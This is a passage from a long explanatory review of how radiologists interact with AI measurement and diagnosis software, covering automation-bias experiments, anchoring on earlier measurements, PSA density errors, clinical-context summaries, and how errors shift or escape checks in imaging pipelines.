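The comparison probably overstates the software's accuracy. A senior paediatric radiologist and a senior paediatric endocrinologist set the correct answers for the test, and a pair with the same job descriptions had labelled the local X-rays used for training. If they were the same two people, the software had partly learned to reproduce their habits. Rubin made a similar complaint about bone age research in general. Software trained and tested on human readings learns to predict what a radiologist would say, and nobody can show that it is better than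 the radiologists who set the standard.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Neither bone age study deliberately gave radiologists a wrong number. Researchers who have controlled the errors have mostly used diagnoses.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

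| Experience of radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group of mammograms wrong. Sánchez calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. But the two columns describe different mammograms, and the radiologists never rated any of them without a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to rate, some of the difference between the columns was not caused by the suggestions.

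Explaining the AI's suggestions didn't help much. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 92 radiologists rate both breasts in 15 mammography examinations, with one AI suggestion per breast. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. Some radiologists could open a heatmap of suspicious areas or a list of the features behind the suggestion. Others first watched a video about AI's strengths, weaknesses, or both. Wrong suggestions influenced radiologists under all these conditions. A kidney outline may still be useful as an explanation, because it shows exactly which tissue the software counted, while a heatmap shows only roughly where the suspicious areas are.

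In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no software in the first session. In the other three, they had results from a sham program, which called four of the cancers normal and eight of the healthy chests abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues analysed the answers of five radiologists and excluded a sixth, who had seen through the cover story.

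| Session | Cancers missed, of those the program called normal | Unneeded scans, for healthy chests it called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists rarely missed the four cancers on their own, but missed them between a fifth and a third of the time when the program called the X-ray normal. This is good evidence that the advice itself changed their answers.

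The evidence that presentation matters is weaker. Radiologists ordered more unneeded scans when they believed the results would stay in the patient's record than when they believed the results would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to disagree with software on the record because agreeing looks safer if the case goes to court. But five radiologists reading eight X-rays each make 40 readings per session, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings. The difference in missed cancers could also easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, departments that log the software's original number to audit the physician's changes may be discouraging those changes.

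The lower miss rate with boxes is also based on two or three readings. The program drew no box on a cancer it called normal, so boxes could have helped radiologists find those cancers only indirectly, perhaps by saving effort on the other X-rays. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same images three times.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, weak spots in an artery that bulge and may burst, on MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans with and without the software, which had put at least one false mark on ten of them. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 readings without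 the software, but in only 7 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI in 9 of the 30 readings without the software and in 21 with it. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

Even so, the inexperienced radiologists' use of the software probably did more good than harm. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Overall, the nine radiologists found more aneurysms with the software, correctly cleared the same share of patients, and finished each scan about 43 seconds sooner. But none of the scans had an aneurysm that the software had missed, so the experiment did not test the kind of error that sharply reduced detection in Taib and colleagues' breast screening experiment.

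Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A false mark can therefore affect a patient's care even after a radiologist has read the scan correctly.

### Why these rates don't carry over to practice

In most of these experiments, the software was wrong far more often than good software should be in a hospital. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the opening set were wrong. If software were wrong on 3% of mammograms, and radiologists were just as easily misled, it would cause a tenth as many mistakes.

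However, radiologists might not be misled as easily. Frequent errors teach people to be suspicious. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 student and qualified radiographers saw the results of a program that was right on only 12 of 21 bone X-ray examinations, and their trust in it fell during the study. Rare errors are harder to watch for, so each one could be more dangerous. An experiment with many errors can therefore overstate the total harm while understating the risk from each error.

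A high error rate is realistic for some kinds of result. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. In 1,000 scans, software that found every aneurysm and wrongly marked 5% of the people without one would produce 20 correct marks and 49 false ones. Kim and colleagues make the same point about rare conditions in general. Radiologists may therefore spend much of their time rejecting false marks even when the software is good.

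Researchers who use sham software can choose its errors, but they also have to give radiologists a reason to trust it. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that each program had done well in testing. In a hospital, trust grows over months of use, which may be why the radiologists using pulmonary embolism software came to reject fewer of its flags. Radiologists in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but they can't show how many patients it harms.

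### Anchoring on earlier measurements

Both software and people can mislead a radiologist. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

An earlier number can have this effect even if it is meaningless. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, radiologists saw random values before estimating whether mammograms showed cancer. Their first estimates closely followed those values. They then adjusted their estimates, but not by enough, and their final answers were not clearly related to whether the woman had cancer. This experiment is closer to measurement than the ones with diagnostic categories, because both the anchor and the answer were numbers.

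Cancer patients have many scans, and the radiologist usually has the previous measurements. Under RECIST, a common set of rules for judging whether treatment is working, the radiologist adds up the diameters of selected tumours. The cancer counts as having progressed if the total rises by at least 20%, and by at least 5 mm, from its lowest point. Progression is often a reason to change treatment. *RECIST 1.1 assessments variability* points out that a one-millimetre difference between two radiologists' measurements can decide whether a patient's disease counts as stable.

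In *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) observe that radiologists tend to confirm the previous measurement, although people think of measuring as objective. They describe a radiologist who measured two liver tumours on nine successive scans and concluded that the disease was stable. A direct comparison of the second and eighth scans showed that the tumour had clearly grown. The paper supports its observation with one example, not an experiment, but the weighting model shows how such an error could build up.

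A tumour that measures 50 mm and grows by 2 mm between scans reaches 60 mm, the threshold for progression, on the fifth follow-up scan. Now suppose the radiologist combines what they see with the last reported value, which replaces the software's measurement in the formula.

| Weight on the previous report | Reported size on the fifth follow-up scan | First follow-up scan reported as progression |
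|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 mm | Fifth |
| 0.5 | 58 mm | Sixth |
| 0.8 | 55 mm | Ninth |

With a scan every two months, a weight of 0.8 would delay the finding by eight months. On the first follow-up scan, the radiologist would report growth of 0.4 mm. Nobody would notice anything odd during the delay, because each report would be close to the one before.

A radiologist can make a similar mistake without anchoring, by measuring correctly but comparing only with the previous scan. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a 71-year-old man with a small lung nodule after surgery for colon cancer. His radiologist compared each scan with the one before and reported no change. The whole series showed that the nodule was slowly growing, and it turned out to be a metastasis.

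Software that measures every scan afresh has an advantage over people because the previous report doesn't influence its measurement. But once that measurement is in the report, it can influence the next radiologist. If the software outlined only part of a tumour in March, a radiologist who sees that result and measures by hand in May may also record a diameter that is too small.

### The experiments that are missing

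Very few experiments test what radiologists do with a wrong measurement. Eng's trial and the study by Chang and colleagues involved a measurement, but the researchers planted no errors in it. In the mammogram, chest X-ray and aneurysm experiments, the researchers controlled which results were wrong, but those results were categories or marks rather than measurements such as kidney volume, nodule size or tumour diameter.

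The findings about diagnoses may not apply to measurements, because a measurement can be wrong by any amount. A radiologist is unlikely to notice a kidney volume that is 5% too low but ought to notice one that is 80% too low. The most dangerous errors are probably in between, large enough to change treatment but too small to look strange.

Bone age may also be a poor guide to other measurements. A radiologist can estimate bone age from an atlas in a couple of minutes and compare it with the software's answer. Few radiologists can estimate the volume of a pair of polycystic kidneys to within 10% by eye, and tracing them is slow. Without their own estimate for comparison, radiologists will probably accept the software's number unless they find a fault in its outline of the kidneys.

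A better experiment would give radiologists kidney scans with mostly correct outlines and a few that the researchers had altered to make the volume 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% too low. Some radiologists would see the outline and others only the number. The researchers could then compare each final volume with the altered one and with a careful tracing, and calculate the weight for each size of error. If the weight stayed near 1 when the volume was 40% too low, the physician's check would give almost no protection.

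## Why a measurement needs laboratory results and medical history

A radiologist can confirm that a measurement is correct and still not know what it means for the patient. One patient had a kidney volume of 896 mL, but the severity class also depended on the patient's age and height. Interpreting many other measurements also requires *clinical context*, which is information about the patient from outside the current images, such as laboratory results, treatment and earlier reports.

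### PSA density

The prostate makes a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and some of it enters the blood. Cancer can raise the level, but so can benign enlargement or inflammation, as *Assessing Cancer Presence in Prostate MRI Using Multi-Encoder Cross-Attention Networks* points out. Because a large prostate makes more PSA even when it is healthy, physicians often divide the blood level by the size of the gland:

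PSA density = blood PSA ÷ prostate volume

A man with a PSA of 6 ng/mL and a prostate of 60 mL has a PSA density of 0.10. If software outlines only part of the gland and reports 36 mL, the density becomes 0.17. The usual threshold is 0.15. A UK consensus meeting, reported in *National implementation of multi‐parametric magnetic resonance imaging for prostate cancer detection*, described this threshold as useful but allowed hospitals to choose a lower one.

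The decision at that threshold depends on how suspicious the MRI looks, which radiologists score from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale. In *Comparison of PSA density and lesion volume strategies for selecting men*, men with an uncertain score of 3 have a biopsy if their PSA density is 0.15 or more, and otherwise return to their general practitioner for monitoring. Under that rule, this man would have an avoidable biopsy because the outline was incomplete, even though his blood test was accurate.

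Because the density is calculated by dividing by the volume, underestimating the volume changes the density more than overestimating it by the same percentage. A volume 40% too low raises the density by 67%, while a volume 40% too high lowers it by only 29%. An outline that covers 36 mL of a 60 mL prostate, and no tissue outside it, has a Dice score of 0.75. One version of the program *AutoProstate* averaged 0.91 for the whole gland, but even a score of 0.91 can go with a volume 16% too low. With that error, a 45 mL prostate would measure 38 mL, and this man's density would rise from 0.13 to 0.16.

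AutoProstate puts PSA density straight into an automatic report. *Zone-Specific PSA Density from AI-Assisted mp-MRI as a Predictor of Prostate Cancer* used densities calculated from uncorrected software outlines. Automatic outlines can still improve on the quick ellipsoid formula. Han, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated voxel-based prostate volumetry improves PSA density–based detection*, compared the two in 489 men with a PSA between 4 and 10 ng/mL and concluded that counting voxels made the density better at detecting significant cancer.

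The same PSA density can also call for different decisions, even when it is correct. The table combines cancer risks from *The effects of prostate volume and PI-RADS category on optimal PSA-density thresholds* with an Italian screening programme's biopsy rules from *Early Activation of a Multilevel Prostate Cancer Screening Model*.

| PI-RADS score | Chance of significant cancer at a density of 0.15 | When the Italian programme offers a biopsy |
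|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 3% | Considered at 0.20 or more |
| 3 | 14.8% | At 0.10 or more |
| 4 | 52% | At any density |
| 5 | 77.4% | At any density |

Under the Italian rules, the 36 mL mistake wouldn't change whether the man has a biopsy. With an MRI score of 3, he would have one at a density of either 0.10 or 0.17, and with a score of 1 or 2 he wouldn't have one at either density. A physician therefore needs to know the PSA, the MRI score and the local rule to tell how much an error in the volume matters.

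Suppose a man's prostate really does measure 36 mL and his density of 0.17 is correct, but his prostate was inflamed when he gave the blood sample. The European Association of Urology's *Prostate cancer* (2021) requires a second test two to four weeks later to confirm a raised PSA. If his PSA has fallen to 3.6 ng/mL, his density is 0.10. Neither the software nor the laboratory made a mistake, yet the first density would have misled anyone who didn't know about the inflammation. According to *Comparison of Prostate Cancer Detection*, a physician should also weigh age and previous biopsies before doing a biopsy on a man with a score of 3.

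### A tumour that grows after treatment

Suppose a patient's only measured tumour shrank from 30 mm to 20 mm during treatment and has now grown to 25 mm. Software that compares the latest scan only with the first will report that the tumour is 17% smaller. If it also has the middle scan, it will report that the tumour has grown 25% from its smallest size, which is enough for progression under RECIST. Even with all three scans, a physician needs laboratory results and medical history to interpret the growth.

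| What the record shows | What the extra 5 mm may be | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| The same chemotherapy throughout | Cancer that no longer responds to the drug | Consider another treatment |
| Immunotherapy begun eight weeks ago | Cancer, or immune cells entering the tumour | Scan again before giving up the drug |
| Focused radiotherapy to a brain tumour nine months ago | Cancer, or tissue damaged by radiation | More specialised imaging, or a biopsy |
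| A new drug begun three days ago | Growth from before the drug could work | Use this scan as the new starting point |

A radiologist who knows only the diameters may report progression in all four cases, and in the second case the patient could then be taken off a drug that is working.

### When the child's disease affects agreement

Medical history can also suggest when to be wary of the software. In *Beyond chronological age*, Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial bone age program on 1,516 hand X-rays from a hospital in Dresden. Three paediatric radiologists had already rated the X-rays in routine work, without software but knowing each child's age, sex and disease.

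| Reason for the X-ray | Children | Average age | Average disagreement | Same bone age from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic, such as a curved spine | 152 | 13.9 years | 4.1 months | 61.2% |
| Genetic or hormonal, such as short stature | 1,179 | 10.7 years | 6.6 months | 43.8% |
| Cancer | 185 | 9.2 years | 6.7 months | 40.5% |

The software and the radiologists agreed least on children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder that can make bones mature early. They gave the same bone age for only 27% of these 37 children, and the radiologists' ratings averaged about seven months higher. The intraclass correlation was still above 0.9 in every disease group, partly because the bone ages varied so widely, as the kidney volumes did.

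The orthopaedic patients were also the oldest, and the gap between software and radiologist varied with age, but age probably isn't the whole explanation. The 74 children with delayed puberty were almost as old, at 13.7 years, and the two methods gave the same answer for only 45.9% of them.

Schön and colleagues suggest that radiologists recognise unusual patterns of growth, while the software is built for normal ones. That is plausible, but the study had no independent standard to show whether the radiologists or the software was right, and knowing the disease could have swayed the radiologists. In children with early puberty, whose bone development a radiologist would expect to be advanced, the radiologists' ratings were 3.8 months higher than the software's. Expectation can't explain the whole difference, though, because the radiologists' ratings were also 2.8 months higher in short children,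 whose bone development is often delayed. To separate skill from expectation, researchers would have to give radiologists the same images with and without the history.

### An experiment that separated software from history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the clinical history, with the software's estimates, or with both. The history contained the referring physician's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the software estimated the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone.

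Most of the radiologists (159) read cases from 60 different patients, 15 under each condition. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The last 35 read 50 cases without the software and then again with it. All gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

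| Outcome | Effect of the history | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the experts' answer | 4.0% smaller | No significant change |
| Distance from the software's estimate | No significant change | 18.3% smaller |
| Time per patient | Longer | 4% longer |

The history helps, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the radiologists' estimates were on average 0.22 away from the experts' answer, and the history reduced that by less than 0.01. The experts had also read the history, so if a note pointed both them and a radiologist towards the same wrong diagnosis, the radiologist would score better. Some of the 4% improvement may therefore reflect shared information rather than better diagnosis.

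More surprisingly, the software did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved towards its estimates. They did better when the software was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worse when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range, and the two effects cancelled out. Only 48% of the radiologists did better with the software than without it.

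Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions. It uses odds, which are the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds of final estimate = b × evidence from software + d × log odds of own estimate

The evidence from the software is the change in log odds that its estimate would justify. A radiologist who combined everything perfectly would have b and d equal to 1. The estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the software far too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the software's estimate as evidence separate from their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

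Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 50%. The software analyses the same image and estimates 30%. It has no information that the radiologist lacks, and its estimate is lower, so the radiologist should stay at 50% or go lower. But a radiologist who treats the 30% as new evidence of pneumonia, because it is above the usual 20%, will raise their estimate to 63% if they give it full weight, or to 53% at the weight found in the experiment. When the software's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the estimates of the radiologists in the experiment on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

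In this example, giving the software too little weight limits the error from counting the shadow twice. Training radiologists to trust the software more, without explaining the overlap, could make their judgments worse in uncertain cases.

Radiologists in the experiments on wrong advice seemed to trust software too much, not too little. Both findings can be true, because a person who moves only a quarter of the way towards every estimate will still be misled by the wrong ones. The advice also took different forms. Agarwal and colleagues provided a precise probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which uses data from the same experiment, distinguishes this kind of advice from a qualitative recommendation.

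The findings don't apply directly to measurements. A prostate volume and a PSA level come from different sources, so a physician who combines them isn't counting the same evidence twice. But if software uses both to produce a cancer score, a physician who then considers the PSA level again may count it twice.

### How history changes reports

Experiments on how clinical history affects radiology reports go back to the 1960s. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 of them. Most found that history made reports more accurate, more confident or more relevant to the physician's question. The studies were often small and had a median quality score of only 4 out of 9.

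The most useful information was often specific. When seven readers learned exactly where an injured hand or foot hurt, instead of just which limb was injured, their accuracy rose from 72% to 80%. In another study, radiologists reading neck MRI scans never described certain artery abnormalities unless they were asked about them, and always did when asked. General information can help much less. Five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays equally well with and without a routine history, but took 6.5 seconds longer when they had the history.

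The gains also vary with the scan and the reader. In one stroke study, a relevant history raised the share of strokes found on CT from 38% to 52% but made no difference on MRI, which showed nearly all of them anyway. According to *Radiology reporting*, five experienced radiologists improved only from 77% to 80% on plain X-rays. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found that experienced readers gained less than residents, though it had only one resident and two experienced readers.

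History can mislead as well. In an early experiment in the review, readers found 84% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays when the history suggested them and 38% when it didn't. But they also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, all of which the history had suggested. In another, four radiologists read borderline chest X-rays of children who might have bronchiolitis, a lung infection. They reported more signs of disease on normal X-rays when the history suggested an infection. A third study included five cases with an incorrect history, and in three of them the report became less accurate after the radiologist read that history.

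Withholding the history until after the reading would protect against this but may lose much of the history's benefit. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their accuracy score was 0.745 when they read the history before the image, 0.693 when they read it afterwards, and 0.675 without it. The history seems to have helped them notice things as they looked, which it can't do once a radiologist has finished looking.

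### How the history reaches the radiologist

A radiologist usually learns why a patient needs a scan from a line or two in the order, and some of that information can get lost on the way. *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information* (Mills, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) compared paper orders from clinics with what radiologists at a Michigan hospital received after clerks typed the orders in. One entry was a row of the letter "a". In others, "shoulder pain" had become "pain", and "pulmonary embolism" had become "PE", which can also mean pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung.

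The retyped text matched the order completely in about 60% of cases (the published counts suggest 65%). After the clerks had a short training session and a poster at each desk, the figure was 81%. Electronic ordering can avoid the retyping, but it can't add what the referring physician left out. Mills and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 24% of orders lacked information vital for interpreting the images.

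A radiologist who needs more information has to search the patient's record, telephone somebody, or rely on other staff. In one study that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared 315 orders with the full notes and judged that missing or incorrect details could have affected the interpretation in 43% of cases. Technologists can ask the patient where it hurts, and radiologists in another study considered the technologists' extra notes important for 69% of examinations.

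Software can now search the record instead and fetch structured items, such as the latest PSA and its date. A language model (software that generates text) can condense years of notes into a paragraph. For the man with the inflamed prostate, a good summary would put the PSA of 6 next to the date of his infection.

Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than invented details. A radiologist can discover that a biopsy never took place by following the summary's link to the source and finding no biopsy there. But if the summary leaves out the infection, there is no link to follow and every sentence may be true, so only someone who reads the full record will notice the omission.

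Tailoring a summary to the physician's question makes it shorter but can also make it more likely to omit relevant medical history. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) shows that a model given a specific task can omit important findings it would otherwise report, and warns that software may narrow a clinician's attention in this way. A summary written to answer "Has the tumour grown?" might list every diameter but leave out the radiotherapy that explains the growth.

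A summary that contains 19 of the 20 relevant facts would score 95% on a simple completeness measure, even if the missing fact were the radiotherapy. In a more useful test, physicians would first read the full record and list the facts that could change the report. Researchers would then count how many of those facts the summary omitted or got wrong, and check whether radiologists who used the summary wrote different reports.

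How much time a summary saves depends on whether the radiologist used to search the record. Suppose a search takes three minutes, while reading a summary and opening two of its sources takes 70 seconds. A radiologist who always searched would save 110 seconds per scan, but one who never did would spend an extra 70 seconds, or about 47 minutes over 40 scans. That extra time could be worthwhile for a cancer patient with a long history but not for a routine chest X-ray.

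### Who should have the context

A hospital can give laboratory results and medical history to the physician, the software, or both. Giving them only to the physician keeps the software's measurement independent of what anybody expects to find, but the software may then fail without warning on unusual patients, as it perhaps did on some of the Dresden children. If only the software has them, the physician can't explain a surprising result or recognise that the software has used an old PSA result.

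The software and the clinician may well each become more accurate if both have the patient's laboratory results and medical history. The software in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), for example, averages a prediction from a chest X-ray and another from the patient's record, with equal weight. But a clinician who has read the same record may take the software's agreement as confirmation, when part of that agreement comes from counting the record twice.

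When a radiologist and a program use the same laboratory results and medical history, one incorrect entry can also cause both to make an error. Suppose the history is wrong for 4% of patients, and a radiologist and a program that use it are each wrong for half of those patients and 5% of the others. Suppose also that a program without the history is wrong for 8% of all patients. If nothing else links their errors, the radiologist and the program are both wrong for about 1.2% of patients when the program uses the history and about 0.5% when it doesn't.

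| | Program has the history | Program doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's errors per 10,000 patients | 680 | 680 |
| Program's errors per 10,000 patients | 680 | 800 |
| Patients for whom both are wrong | 124 | 54 |

The program without the medical history makes more mistakes but is a better check on the radiologist. When only one of them is wrong, the disagreement gives the radiologist a reason to look again. If both use the history, they could be wrong in the same direction more than twice as often, with no disagreement to prompt a second look.

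Real errors are more closely linked than this, because both work from the same image. Withholding the record doesn't guarantee independence. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) cites research in which software worked out the type of scanner and the patient's demographics from the image alone. Such clues can indicate how ill a patient is likely to be. The paper argues that an X-ray program is more useful if it relies on visible signs of disease than if it infers context the clinician already has.

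The clinical information that measurement software needs probably depends on the step. Software can outline a prostate without a PSA level, and it shouldn't adjust the outline to suit one. It does need information about anything that changes what it is measuring, such as a removed kidney or a disease outside its training data. The software or the physician uses the PSA level afterwards to calculate PSA density, and the result should identify the blood test used and its date.

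## Whether errors move to stages that people check less

A PSA density can be wrong because the outline of the prostate is incomplete, the blood test is out of date, or somebody mistyped the volume. Better outlining software corrects only the first of these errors. A common worry about automation is that the others get worse, because people who no longer measure by hand stop noticing what goes wrong before and after the measurement.

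This worry combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that automation causes an *error shift*, in which errors fall at one stage of the pipeline and rise at a stage that people check less. The second is that patients end up worse off. That depends on the number of *escaped errors*, which pass every check and reach the clinical decision.

### Counting the errors that escape

To count escaped errors, multiply the number of errors made at each stage by the share that nobody catches, and add up the stages:

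escaped errors = sum over all stages of [errors made × (1 − share caught)]

An error is caught if someone notices and corrects it before the clinical decision. Each error counts once, at the stage where it began, so a wrong volume that leads to a wrong severity class is one error.

Suppose people measure 1,000 scans by hand and make 40 errors, and their colleagues catch half of the errors. Suppose also that software makes fewer errors on the same scans, but its errors look plausible and radiologists catch only 10% of them.

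| Measurement of 1,000 scans | Errors made | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| By good software | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| By poorer software | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

Errors are harder to see with the good software, but fewer than half as many reach patients as when people do the measuring. The poorer software makes far fewer errors than people do, yet slightly more errors reach patients. Software that makes about 22 errors would let through as many as human measurement does.

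A hospital knows only about the errors that somebody caught. With the poorer software, its recorded errors would fall from 20 to 2 or 3, which would look like a great success. Incident reports, in which staff describe errors they have noticed, have the same weakness, so a fall in reports can mean either fewer errors or less checking.

The count also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. If one in ten of the 20 uncaught manual errors changes a treatment decision, they lead to 2 wrong decisions. If half of the good software's 9 uncaught errors do so, they lead to 4 or 5.

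An error shift involves at least two stages, so suppose the good software also chooses which image series to measure. When people made this choice, they made 5 errors and their colleagues caught 40%, leaving 3 uncaught. The software makes 12 errors and people catch 25%, leaving 9 uncaught. Errors have shifted to the choice of series, but the total uncaught across both stages has fallen from 23 to 18. An error shift can therefore occur without making patients worse off.

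### Errors that were there all along

Automation can also reveal errors that already existed, which are easily mistaken for errors that have moved to another stage. In *Clinical Quality Control of MRI Total Kidney Volume Measurements*, software drafted kidney outlines on five MRI series from each of 109 examinations, and three observers corrected them. When two series from the same examination gave volumes more than 10% apart, the researchers looked for a fault in the images. They found faults in 81 of the 545 series, affecting 49 examinations.

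| Fault | Series affected | Typical effect on the volume |
|---|---|---|
| The patient breathed during the scan | 35 | 7.8% too high |
| The patient held their breath at different depths | 25 | 4.4% too low |
| Two blocks of images overlapped | 17 | 8.7% too high |
| Part of a kidney lay outside the image | 4 | 8% to 29% too low |

The software caused none of these faults. Patients breathe during scans, and technologists sometimes miss the end of a kidney, no matter how the hospital measures the volume. But few hospitals would trace every patient's kidneys five times by hand, and a hospital that measured only one series would have nothing to compare it with.

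If a hospital adopted this method and counted its known errors, image faults would seem to rise from almost none to 15% of series, even though fewer wrong volumes were reaching patients. To find out whether image faults had become more common, the hospital would have to apply the same comparison to scans from before the change. If those scans had just as many faults, the software had only revealed existing ones.

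### Before the measurement

A radiologist rating bone age manually will notice at once if the X-ray shows an elbow, and will look for the right image.

In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested whether software that estimates bone age from hand radiographs would detect images of other things. They used a free online program that had won a 2017 competition for estimating bone age, with an average error of about 4 months. They gave it 50 images each of children's elbows, adults' chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. It returned a bone age for all 350 without a warning, and took about a second for each, as it did for hands.

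A technologist might mislabel an elbow X-ray as a hand and send it to a bone age program. When one program was given elbow X-rays, its bone age estimates averaged 5.2 years, while the children's average age was 10.3. Such a result could look like a serious delay in growth, which may be what the physician suspected when ordering the X-ray.

The same program also made errors on X-rays of hands. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) describes how a team in Maryland altered 1,202 hand X-rays that the developers hadn't used to build the program. Turning them upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and produced 30% more errors large enough to change the diagnosis. Changing the brightness, contrast or resolution also made the program less accurate, but adding a marker for left or right did not. A representative of the program's developer asked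 how often such changes occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the study, agreed that some were extreme but said that rotated images were not uncommon.

A radiologist estimating bone age with an atlas can easily correct an upside-down X-ray by turning it. But if software has already calculated a bone age from the upside-down image, the radiologist may turn the image afterward, and the screen would then show an upright hand beside that bone age with no sign of the mistake.

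These tests show a weakness in one program but don't measure how often it harms anyone. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, say that the version they tested is no longer publicly available, and Yi and colleagues note that the paid version may be able to reject unsuitable images. BoneXpert rejects about 0.4% of images, according to *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*. However, an earlier version didn't always reject X-rays of children who were too young for it, and users were responsible for not submitting them.

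A switch from one type of MRI series to another is harder to notice. *Clinical Quality Control* points out that the resulting apparent kidney growth of about 3% may be more than the growth tolvaptan prevents in a year. A person who traces the kidneys knows which series they are using, but a radiologist who receives a finished number may not.

### During the measurement

People who trace kidneys mostly disagree about where the edge lies, but software can also mark the wrong organ. *Deployed Deep Learning Kidney Segmentation for Polycystic Kidney Disease MRI* (2022) describes software that a New York team developed on 213 examinations. The volumes it measured differed from radiologists' by 2% to 3% on average, but RSNA's *Deep Learning Helps Provide Accurate Kidney Volume Measurements* shows the worst errors from the software's first use on new patients. The software marked a collapsed colon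 as the left kidney. It also marked part of a stomach, a bladder, a liver cyst and the fat in one patient's elbow as kidney, and missed two kidney cysts next to the liver.

A person tracing a kidney wouldn't include an elbow, and a radiologist who looks at the software's outline will probably see that mistake immediately.

Researchers at the same hospital later trained a new model that found the two largest marked regions and discarded stray marks far from them. This removes the mistakes a reviewer would spot most easily. A liver cyst that touches the kidney is harder for the software to exclude and easier for a reviewer to overlook. As software improves, it may therefore make fewer errors while reviewers catch a smaller share of them, as in the example of the good software.

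Automation can also make a second opinion less useful. The three observers in *Clinical Quality Control* typically differed by less than 1%, much less than people who trace independently do. But all three had started from the same software outlines, so if each left the same liver cyst in, they would agree and still be wrong. They also disagreed more on scans where the software's outline needed more correction.

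### Transfer to the report

Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, studied how well people check the text of a report. At University Hospital Basel, residents (physicians training as radiologists) write reports that a senior radiologist corrects before signing. The researchers compared the uncorrected and corrected versions of 78,625 reports from September 2017 to December 2018. The hospital's reports averaged 131 words, and the senior radiologists added or deleted about four words per report.

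The four words they changed most often were "none", "one", "right" and "left", each about once every 9 to 14 reports. The reports were in German, in which "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*. Speech recognition can easily confuse the two, and this one-letter error can turn a report of no bleeding into a report of bleeding.

Vosshenrich and colleagues cite earlier studies that found left-right errors in roughly 1 in 2,000 signed reports. In Basel, senior radiologists changed the word "left" about once every 14 reports, and "right" about as often. The count includes changes that didn't correct left-right errors, such as adding a finding on the left that the resident had overlooked. Proofreading would catch over 99% of left-right errors if every change corrected one, and about 93% if only a tenth did. This is a rough estimate, since the earlier studies came from other hospitals and may have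 missed some errors.

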